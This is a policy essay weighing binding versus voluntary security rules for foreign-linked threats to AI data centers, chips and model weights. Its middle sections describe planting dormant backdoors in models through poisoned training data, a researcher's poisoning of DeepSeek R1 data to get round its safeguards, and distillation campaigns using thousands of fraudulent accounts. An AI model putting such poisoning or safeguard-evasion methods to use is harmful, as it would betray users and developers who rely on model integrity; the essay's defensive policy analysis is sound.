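# When governments should make security rules binding for foreign threats to AI infrastructure

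## What is being protected, from whom, and by what kinds of rule

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, chips, networks, power equipment, software and stored models that companies and governments use to build and run AI systems. A foreign state can attack it outright, supply the parts, own a share of the business, rent the computers from abroad or recruit someone who works there. A foreign-linked threat is any harm that a foreign state could cause or exploit in one of these ways. Security officials must choose which of these threats to regulate with binding rules, which the government can enforce with penalties, refusal of a license or a ban. The alternative is a voluntary measure, meaning guidance, a standard or a commitment that a firm may decline without legal penalty.

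In 2025 the US Department of Commerce was working through a list of this kind. In *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, the Reuters journalist Alper (2026) reported that it contained limits on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, bans on China Telecom's US operations, on the US internet business of two other Chinese carriers and on TP-Link routers, and a bar on Chinese electric trucks and buses. The administration shelved all of these before a planned meeting between the two countries' presidents. TP-Link, a California company that split from a Chinese firm in 2024, denies that it poses any security risk. Within weeks of the shelving, a similar worry led the Federal Communications Commission to make a very broad rule. Routers need the FCC's authorization before anyone can sell them in the US. On March 23, 2026, the agency added foreign-made routers to its Covered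 List of equipment and services that the US government has judged an unacceptable security risk (FCC, 2026).

### The parts, and what an attacker could do to them

An attacker can steal from AI infrastructure, corrupt it, stop it or use it. Which of these matters most depends on the part.

The main fear for stored models is theft. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. The stakes are highest for a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as any available when its developer builds it. The security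 company Irregular studied such theft with the research organization RAND, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct ways of attempting it. A later RAND study counts 44 ways of trying to steal algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which are harder to protect because they are not kept in one place. Neither count measures how often anyone attempts these thefts.

Attackers can also corrupt software and models. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor that stays dormant during normal testing and activates when a chosen trigger appears. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of an AI intrusion-detection system that learns to ignore one attacker's traffic. A rule that relied on testing the finished product could miss such a backdoor. A rule could instead require organizations to vet all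 the public data and outside models they build on, but the same report describes this as impractical for any single organization.

Power and cooling equipment matters mainly because a data center stops without it. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) illustrates the danger of compromised control systems with an October 2026 attack on French supermarkets. The attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of stores, raised the temperature and forced the affected stores to throw out stock. Network equipment carries data between chips and out of the building, so whoever controls it may be able to copy the traffic or cut it off. A foreign state can smuggle chips or study their design, but it often wants their computing power, and for that it may only need to be a paying customer.

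### How a threat comes to be foreign-linked

The most familiar route is through intelligence services and the hackers who work for them. US agencies warn that state-sponsored groups are already placing themselves on American critical infrastructure networks so they can cause disruption in a crisis or war. WilmerHale advises data-center operators to hunt for such dormant access using the steps that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group.

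An insider can steal secrets without hacking. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, Reuters reported. The secrets concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train and run large models. According to the Department of Justice, Ding was founding an AI company in China while at Google, and downloaded the files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning.

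Supplied equipment can pose a threat to a site even if no spy has entered it. Inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid, often have a remote connection. In July 2026 the FCC published a finding by US security agencies that foreign firms could use such connections to switch inverters off or collect data. The finding concerns what the equipment makes possible, which is weaker evidence than a known attack. When the worry is the company more than the product, the company is usually called a high-risk supplier, meaning that a government has found it open to control or pressure by a foreign state of concern. Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, have been on the FCC's Covered List since 2021.

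Buying a stake in a company is a less visible way to gain access. Suppose a foreign fund buys 5% of a data-center company and gets an observer's seat on the board. The fund would not control the company, but it might see non-public technical plans. For this reason, US law lets officials review some minority investments that give the investor board or observer rights or access to non-public technical information.

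Remote access by customers is the route that US officials tried to close most recently. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is a separate matter because renting out computing power doesn't require moving chips into China.

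The last threat on the list is physical attack. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

A single data center can be exposed through all of these routes, but most rules block only one. For example, a ban on Chinese equipment would not have stopped Ding.

### From guidance to ban

Governments and industries have eight main tools, listed here roughly from the most voluntary to the most binding.

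- Guidance is advice. The US standards agency, NIST, has published draft recommendations on protecting AI data centers, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). An operator is free to ignore them.
- A technical standard states requirements precisely enough that someone can check a firm against them. AI developers choose their own. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, note that the security plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a variety of standards.
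- Certification adds an outside check. In a scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI, developers would join by choice, an independent assessor would audit them, and an industry body could withdraw the certificate.
- A condition of a government contract binds only the firms that want the government's business. Cloud providers to US federal agencies, for example, must pass a security review called FedRAMP.
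- A duty to report obliges a firm to tell the government something. Under a US chip rule of November 2026, exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- A duty to secure obliges it to protect itself. The EU's NIS 2 directive requires data-center operators to register with national agencies and strengthen their risk management. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that it carries large fines and personal liability for senior managers.
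- A license requirement forbids an activity until the government approves it. The November chip rule applies one to suppliers who know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.
- A ban forbids the activity altogether, or nearly so. Equipment on the Covered List cannot get FCC authorization, so in general nobody can import, market or sell it in the US, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *FCC Issues Updates to Covered List Entry on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains.

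The labels can be misleading. A binding duty to report may cost a firm much less to meet than a contract condition it is free to decline. The inverter ban exempts products that the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security approves, so it works much like a license requirement. One rule can also combine several tools. The Department of Justice's data security rule bans some transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China-linked companies and permits many other dealings with them if the US firm meets set cybersecurity requirements, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Finalizes Rule Restricting Sensitive Data Transfers To Countries Of Concern*.

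Mitch and colleagues rated four approaches along this range. They expected self-regulation with some government help to achieve low security, industry certification medium-low, authorization for federal use medium, and government-enforced standards high. They also expected government enforcement to burden industry the most. The ratings are judgments based on compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care and on 17 interviews. Nobody has yet tested the four approaches side by side on AI companies.

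A binding rule also has to define whom it covers, usually by setting a threshold, the measurable value at which an asset or firm enters a tier. A tier is a class of assets or firms with its own set of duties. The chip rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that this equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. TPP is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure. Officials are worried about the AI that a customer could build with the chips. For models, the common proxy is the number of FLOPs in a training run, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

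### The American patchwork

The United States has no single security regime for data centers. Operators face overlapping rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign stakes in data-center businesses and some purchases of land near military sites. A Justice Department rule covers sensitive data. Export controls cover advanced chips and, since November 19, 2026, more remote access to them, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms. The Covered List applies to equipment, as does the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an August order that lets the Secretary of Energy block foreign-linked grid equipment, including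 backup generators. The Commerce Department has a general power over foreign technology supply chains but had issued no draft rule specific to data centers by June 2026. The most capable models fall under a separate, formally voluntary framework. Most of these rules apply because of a transaction, such as a share purchase or a shipment of chips, so running an AI data center does not by itself bring a firm under them.

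### Three questions that people run together

Severity is how bad a threat is, judged by its consequences, its likelihood and how far the harm can be undone. Criticality is how much a country would lose if a given asset were stolen, corrupted or stopped. Even when both are high, a law may or may not be the right remedy.

The drone strikes in the Gulf were a severe threat to facilities that plainly mattered to their customers. A rule could make operators shield their generators or keep spare cooling, which would help somewhat, but no security rule can give a company air defenses. Ding's case is different because the law already forbade the conduct, but criminal law acts after the secrets are gone. Whether to add a duty to screen staff depends partly on whether companies would do enough screening without one. The main worry here is external harm, which is the part of a loss that falls on people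 other than the firm that could have prevented it. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses its investment, but if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks, other people are harmed too.

The inverter ban shows that even after a firm finding of danger, regulators must still decide how far to restrict the equipment. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the FCC substantially narrowed its definition of foreign-made inverters less than a month after listing them, while tightening the rules for those still covered. The grid order makes these decisions separate steps. After finding an undue risk, the Secretary of Energy must weigh reliability, safety and the supply of secure replacements before ordering anyone to disconnect or remove equipment already in place.

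Commerce shelved its measure on Chinese equipment in data centers, and the choice of remedy is still open. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a ban as one possibility and baseline security standards for building access, staff screening and vetting of incoming hardware as another. The standards would cover insiders as well as equipment, but they depend on inspectors finding what a hostile supplier has hidden.

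A remedy can also have drawbacks unrelated to data centers. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Alper that by holding back, Washington was letting Beijing gain new leverage over the US economy. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, thought the delay was understandable because China could answer new controls by cutting off rare-earth minerals. Both can be right, since Pottinger was talking about the threat and Cutler about the risk of acting on it. In November the same administration issued the remote-access rule anyway, and China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply. The February pause is therefore poor evidence that officials thought the threat from Chinese equipment was small.

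## Ranking the threats by severity

Several US methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect use a formula that forecasters applied to floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the size of the loss. Suppose a data center has a 20% chance each year of facing a break-in attempt, one attempt in ten would succeed, and a success would cost $5 billion. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $100 million a year.

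Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works well for floods. Hydrologists have decades of records on how often a river reaches a given height, and engineers can model whether a levee will hold. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models of natural hazards near the state of the art. For terrorism, the council accepted the three factors as a good way to break risk into parts, but concluded that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate it. Unlike rivers, terrorists and foreign intelligence services respond to the defenses they find.

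In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticized the formula for ignoring correlations between its three terms and for producing risks that can't simply be added together. He also argued that its scores don't show a defender how best to spend a budget, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

Multiplying average probabilities can rank threats in the wrong order when the chance of an attempt is correlated with the chance of success. Suppose a successful attack would do equal damage at two hypothetical data centers. At the first, contractors come and go in half the months of the year. An attack has an 80% chance of success in those months and a 20% chance in the others. A spy who watches the site will try only in the busy months, with a probability of 4% a month, or 2% averaged over the year. Multiplying the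 averages gives a 1% monthly chance of a successful attack (2% × 50%), but the true average is 1.6% (half of 4% × 80%). At the second site, the chance of an attempt is always 2% a month and the chance of success is always 60%, which gives 1.2%. Multiplying the averages therefore wrongly ranks the second site as more dangerous.

One practical response is to rely less on guesses about attackers. According to the National Research Council, FEMA, the US disaster agency, cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programs for this reason.

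### Equal averages, unequal losses

The formula also treats very different losses as equal. Suppose one threat has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, and another has a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Both average $500 million a year. If the $50 billion loss is permanent, but victims of the $1 billion loss recover 80% of it by repairing equipment and winning back customers, the lasting loss from the frequent threat averages 50% × $200 million, or $100 million a year, a fifth of the lasting loss from the rare one.

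Rare threats are also harder to learn from. A firm that suffers an outage every other year finds out what went wrong and can fix it. But the $50 billion loss has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of happening at least once in ten years, so a decade will probably pass without any sign that the defenses were too weak.

The formula would work in principle if its estimate of consequence included every lasting harm. But nobody knows how to price the harm, including external harm, from a rival state's permanent possession of a frontier model.

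Many organizations rank threats with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Cox warned that such grids can do worse than random ranking when frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little practical use of that warning in the public health literature six years later. Threats to AI infrastructure roughly fit this pattern, because rivals send models millions of queries while thefts of a leading model are rare. Comparing these threats in words is safer than scoring the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two.

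### Attackers who change route

Suppose a spy agency has a 10% chance this year of stealing a model by hacking the developer's network and a 2% chance of doing it by bribing an employee. A new security rule cuts the chance of theft by hacking to 2%. The agency then puts more effort into recruiting employees, which raises the chance of theft by bribery to 8%. The total chance of theft falls only from 12% to 10%.

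This changes whether the rule is worth having. If the theft would cost $50 billion, an analyst who looked only at the network would estimate that the rule prevents $4 billion of expected losses a year, when it actually prevents $1 billion. If compliance cost $2 billion a year, the analyst would expect the rule to save a net $2 billion a year, but it would lose $1 billion.

Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leaves the smallest loss after that response. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prevent 90% of the deaths from one plan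 or 80% of the deaths from both.

In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, and has a 40% chance of learning that it would not and switching to plan A. Splitting the defense budget between the two plans then saves an average of 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending B alone. A conventional analyst would spend the whole budget on B because it looks like the attacker's obvious choice. Brown and Cox agree with that approach if research could not change the attacker's estimates much.

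A ranking can even become wrong because attackers read it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who sees the defender's list of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and chooses the one in the middle. A government that publishes a ranking to justify a new law gives its adversaries the same opportunity.

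Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the formula with several colleagues, objected to this critique on the grounds that intelligence analysts already consider what attackers know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot allow for information they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic holds, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. Two-level models also need a list of the attacker's options, which a defender may not have. For officials with little data, it seems most sensible to keep the three headings, write down what they know under each, and ask where a blocked attacker would go next.

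### RAND's scale of attackers

A vulnerability estimate means little unless it specifies the attacker, because a lock that stops a burglar may not stop an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a scale for this purpose, with five levels of operational capacity (OC) for attackers and five matching security levels (SL) for defenses.

| Level | The attacker (OC) | What the defense (SL) should achieve |
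|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
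| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by those powers |

The scale also gives some indication of how often operations occur. A top cyber power can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, that chance is 64% over twenty independent attempts.

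RAND built the scale from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, who helped rate how feasible each route to the weights was for each kind of attacker. Eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its outline of SL5 included eight independent layers of security and storing the weights on a network with no outside connection whenever the model is not in use.

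FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from an American think tank, found that the most common security standards were not designed for sites that train AI models. Conventional defenses inspect traffic entering and leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the building, often too fast to monitor by ordinary means. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training so they can recover from a crash. A certificate under one of these standards is therefore weak evidence that a developer could stop a state from stealing its weights. FAI proposes the modest fix of starting from the strictest US government baseline and adding AI-specific requirements.

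There is little evidence on how secure developers are today. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were much lower. The task force is an industry group of about 40 people that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. Thiergart's estimate was a personal impression, and it is now more than a year old.

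In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the know-how behind models. They concluded that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how companies work, with limits on researchers' travel and government-standard vetting of staff, and might require government help. Companies that may someday want such protection should plan now for the parts that take longest, such as buildings and supply-chain checks. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers who wrote the original RAND study have called for a national sprint to reach level 5.

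### Six threats compared

The table below ranks six threats by how hard their harms are to undo, starting with the hardest. The order is a judgment, and some entries are uncertain.

| Threat | Worst consequence | Attacker needed | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time to detection | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theft of weights | A hostile state runs a frontier model without safeguards and wipes out years of another country's lead | An insider (OC3) at a weakly defended developer; OC4 or OC5 at a strong one | No; nobody can recall a copy | Possibly years | At least one leak of a leading model by 2024 |
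| 2. Tampering with a model or its training data | Hidden malicious behavior in a model that governments and companies use daily | One person for public data; usually an insider for private data | Partly; developers can retrain the model, but its past work stays suspect | Unknown; a backdoor can stay dormant through testing | A researcher's backdoor in a Chinese model in 2025; experiments |
| 3. Copying abilities by mass querying | A rival cheaply reproduces a model's best abilities without its safeguards | An AI company with chips and false accounts | No, though the copied abilities go out of date | Sometimes while the campaign is running | Three campaigns that one developer disclosed in 2026 |
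| 4. Renting chips through third countries | A rival state catches up using chips it could not buy | A paying customer, perhaps with a middleman | Partly; a provider can cut off access but cannot take back a trained model | Depends on how well providers check customers | Press reports on a supplier in Southeast Asia |
| 5. Sabotage through equipment or power | Long outages at many sites that share a part | Usually OC3 or above for tampered hardware; less for exposed controls | Mostly, by replacing the equipment | Immediate for an outage; months or years for dormant access | US warnings; attacks on controls in other industries |
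| 6. Physical attack | Deaths, destroyed chips and regional outages | Armed forces or an armed group | Mostly, at high cost, except for deaths | Immediate | The March 2026 drone strikes |

Stolen weights can do harm for as long as the model remains useful. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a theft could erase years of technological advantage. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither case is evidence of theft by a foreign state.

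The size of model weights gives defenders some help. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them. RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives a security team time to notice. The know-how behind a model lacks this protection because an employee can reveal it in a brief conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources, including careless talk by employees, as their top concern.

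Tampering can require far fewer resources. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safeguards. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models needed hardly any more documents than smaller ones. Frontier models are much larger still, so applying the result to them involves some extrapolation.

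An outsider who poisons public data also cannot be sure the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, while an insider can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI model screened training data for poisoned examples and missed them even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Cruder tampering, which only makes a model worse, is easier to catch because developers test performance throughout training. Subtle tampering by a state or a recruited insider is the severe case, but there is much less public evidence of it than the DeepSeek episode might suggest.

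Mass querying can copy a model's abilities without a break-in. The technique is distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and developers routinely use it on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using it to copy abilities from its model, Claude. By its count, they conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look unusual. Anthropic says it found the campaigns through patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts.

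Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Blocking accounts did little to stop such campaigns, because resellers of access replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Since attackers are known to change routes in these ways, a rule that only required companies to close suspicious accounts might achieve little.

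The allegations come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips. It has publicly described its evidence, including matches between account data and staff at the accused companies, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Fortune (2026) asked where ordinary industry practice begins. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This prediction is plausible, but the query counts are not evidence for it.

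The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, which caused temporary outages, are a much clearer case. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that Iran then warned other US technology giants that they could be next. Customers may hope to switch to another site when one goes down, but companies have had few real opportunities to practice doing so. Operators can still limit the consequences of a strike by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, which is why physical attack ranks low in the table. A larger war could change that if it destroyed several sites at once, including the ones customers had planned to switch to.

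Sabotage can cause similar outages with fewer signs of who is responsible. An attacker could go through the cooling, fire-suppression or door-control systems, which are simpler than the servers and often get less attention. An attacker could also use the management network, through which operators control and update the machines. FAI warns that a compromise there can spread across an entire cluster. Tampering with hardware before delivery is harder because it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer. Equipment that moves data, such as optical transceivers, could also be used for spying. WilmerHale recommends finding out where supposedly redundant systems share a supplier, a piece of built-in software or a substation, since one fault there could disable both the main system and its backup.

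Renting chips through third countries differs from the other five threats because it may not harm the data center, which works normally and gets paid. It may instead harm a country whose lead in AI depends on keeping advanced chips from a rival. The severity depends on how much that lead is worth and whether denying computing power preserves it, and neither is a question about data-center security. The Associated Press report on Megaspeed shows that Chinese companies do obtain computing power this way, but not how much it has helped them. Even so, the US government was worried enough to restrict remote access to chips in November 2026.

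### What happens when irreversibility counts for more

An official who wanted to deal with the most frequent threats first would rank the six very differently.

| Threat | Position by frequency in public evidence | Position by irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 5 | 1 |
| Tampering with a model or its training data | 4 | 2 |
| Mass querying | 1 | 3 |
| Renting chips through third countries | 2 | 4 |
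| Sabotage through equipment or power | 6 | 5 |
| Physical attack | 3 | 6 |

Weight theft moves from fifth place to first, and physical attack falls from third to last. Mass querying stays in the top half, so it deserves attention whichever principle an official prefers. The frequency column is rough because it rests on a handful of cases, and the positions of tampering and weight theft could easily be reversed.

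A more serious problem with ranking by frequency is that public evidence favors threats that are easy to see. Everyone knows within hours that a drone has hit a building, but RAND notes that most advanced state-backed intruders go undiscovered for years. If spies stole one model every year and each theft stayed hidden for three years, after four years the public would know about only one of the four. Victims may also keep quiet. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recounts that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. The low frequency of known weight thefts is thus only weak evidence that thefts are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common.

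The case for putting weight theft first also has a weakness, because stolen models lose value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, so the victim's lead would have shrunk even without the theft. But a hostile state could use the model during those two years to break into power grids or design a weapon, and later progress would not undo that damage. Irreversibility should therefore count most for models that could cause great harm soon after a theft, and much less for models that a rival could soon build alone.

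Sabotage's rank is the most disputed. It is fifth on the assumption that operators can replace what they lose. Thiergart argues that this will stop being true once AI systems do much of AI research, because progress could then become so fast that a delay of weeks or even days would cost a country its lead permanently, even if the equipment could be replaced. If that forecast is right, sabotage belongs near the top of the table during such a race, especially if it is subtle enough to slow a training run without stopping it.

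## Testing whether voluntary measures are enough

A severe threat doesn't always need a law, because firms may already be dealing with it. Officials can test this by asking five questions:

1. Who bears the harm if security fails?
2. Can the firm see the threat?
3. Does one weak firm endanger the rest?
4. Has anyone tried voluntary action, and with what result?
5. Do usable standards exist?

Whether voluntary measures are enough depends mostly on who bears the harm. A firm that would suffer the whole loss and understands the danger has good reason to protect itself, so a law would mostly add paperwork. If the firm doesn't understand the danger, the government can start by explaining it. The case for a binding rule is much stronger when most of the loss would fall on outsiders, or when one firm's poor defenses expose other firms. Officials can then use the results of earlier voluntary efforts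 to decide how long to wait before imposing a rule, and the available standards limit what it can sensibly require.

### Who bears the harm

A firm pays the full cost of its security but may receive only part of the benefit. The Council of Economic Advisers (2018) warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that it can be rational for private firms to spend less on cybersecurity than society needs, because others bear some of the harm.

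A model that the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 helps to estimate the shortfall. In one version, the probability of a breach is

v / (αz + 1)

where z is the firm's spending on security, v is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing, and α measures how much each dollar of spending helps. If a breach would cost the firm L, its expected loss plus its spending comes to

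vL / (αz + 1) + z

Each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of losing its model weights if it spends nothing on security (v = 0.4), α is 0.1 per $ million, and a theft would cost the developer $1,000 million (L). Then αvL is 40, and the best spending for the developer is (√40 − 1) / 0.1, or about $53 million, which lowers the risk of theft to 6.3%.

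In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to include external harm. For society as a whole, L includes everyone's losses. Suppose the theft would also do $9 billion of harm to other people. Then αvL is 400, the best amount to spend is $190 million, and the remaining risk is 2%.

The developer has no financial reason to raise its spending from $53 million to $190 million. The increase would cost it $137 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $43 million, leaving it $94 million worse off. Other people would be $389 million better off.

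These inputs are illustrative, and no one knows the true values for a real developer, but the model still helps show which facts matter. If the external harm were $1,000 million instead of $9,000 million, the best level of spending would be $79 million. Raising spending from $53 million to $79 million would bring society a net benefit of only about $11 million, compared with $296 million in the original example. A rule that cost $20 million to write and enforce, including inspections, would then cost more than the benefit it produced.

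The strength of the attacker matters too. A dollar of security does less to stop a foreign intelligence service than to stop a criminal, and the model represents this with a lower α. The table keeps the other inputs the same, with external harm at $9,000 million.

| α per $ million | Best spending for the firm | Risk that remains | Best spending for everyone | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
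| 0.1 | $53 million | 6.3% | $190 million | 2% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | 20% | $532 million | 6.3% |
| 0.001 | Nothing | 40% | $1,000 million | 20% |

In the bottom row, the first dollar the firm spends would prevent only 40 cents of its own expected loss, so it does best to spend nothing. The same dollar would prevent $4 of loss across society. A developer could therefore rationally defend itself against criminals but give up on stopping a state. Mitch and colleagues similarly think the market is least likely to produce enough security against highly capable states.

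The model also gives regulators a reason for restraint. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, report that for two broad classes of breach probability, a firm's best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending. For the formula used here, the ceiling is 25%. Other researchers have found cases in which the 37% limit fails, so it is only a rough check on a proposed rule. The model also leaves out attackers who switch to another route, so it can overstate what a firm gains by strengthening one defense.

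### Whether the firm can see the threat

A firm can also spend too little because it has misjudged the danger. Suppose the developer in the first example believes v is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. It will spend about $22 million and unknowingly face a 12.6% risk of theft. If someone corrects the mistake, the developer will raise its spending to $53 million and halve its risk. But even with correct information, it won't spend the $190 million that would be best for everyone.

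Foreign-linked threats are especially easy to misjudge because governments keep much of the evidence secret. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2023) reports that some European governments restricted Huawei and ZTE partly on the advice of their intelligence services, and that others made their decisions confidentially. A telecoms company in such a country might learn that it should avoid a supplier but not why.

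Governments can close some of this gap without imposing new duties on anyone, through steps that would be worth taking even if a law followed. Mitch and colleagues recommend faster ways to share classified intelligence with AI developers and a single federal office for developers to deal with. They also suggest that government specialists attack developers' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before adversaries do. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center where developers and security agencies can exchange warnings, which the Trump administration had included in its July 2025 AI plan.

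Secrecy can also be an argument for a binding rule. A firm that can't examine the evidence may reasonably ignore a vague warning, especially if acting on it is expensive. A law would require the firm to act despite its doubts. It would also make a government mistake harder to correct, because the firms best placed to spot it would not know what evidence the government was relying on.

### Whether one weak firm endangers the rest

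Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Four each have a 2% chance of losing their weights to a spy agency this year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that a spy agency gets at least one of the models. Halving the risk at all four careful developers would lower this only to 23%. Cutting the careless developer's risk to 2% would lower it to just under 10%.

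Careful developers can't solve this problem by spending more on their own security. They may even spend less, because a firm can fall behind its rivals by paying for security that they skip. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security and blamed it on the desire to move fast.

Competition can also lead developers to spend more on security. A spy who would settle for any of the five models will try the easiest target, so each developer gains by being a little harder to rob than the others. Some of that spending protects the developer but not the country, because the spy steals from another developer instead. A shared minimum standard would deal with both problems. It would be worth much less if one developer were far ahead, since spies would then concentrate on that developer however well the others protected themselves.

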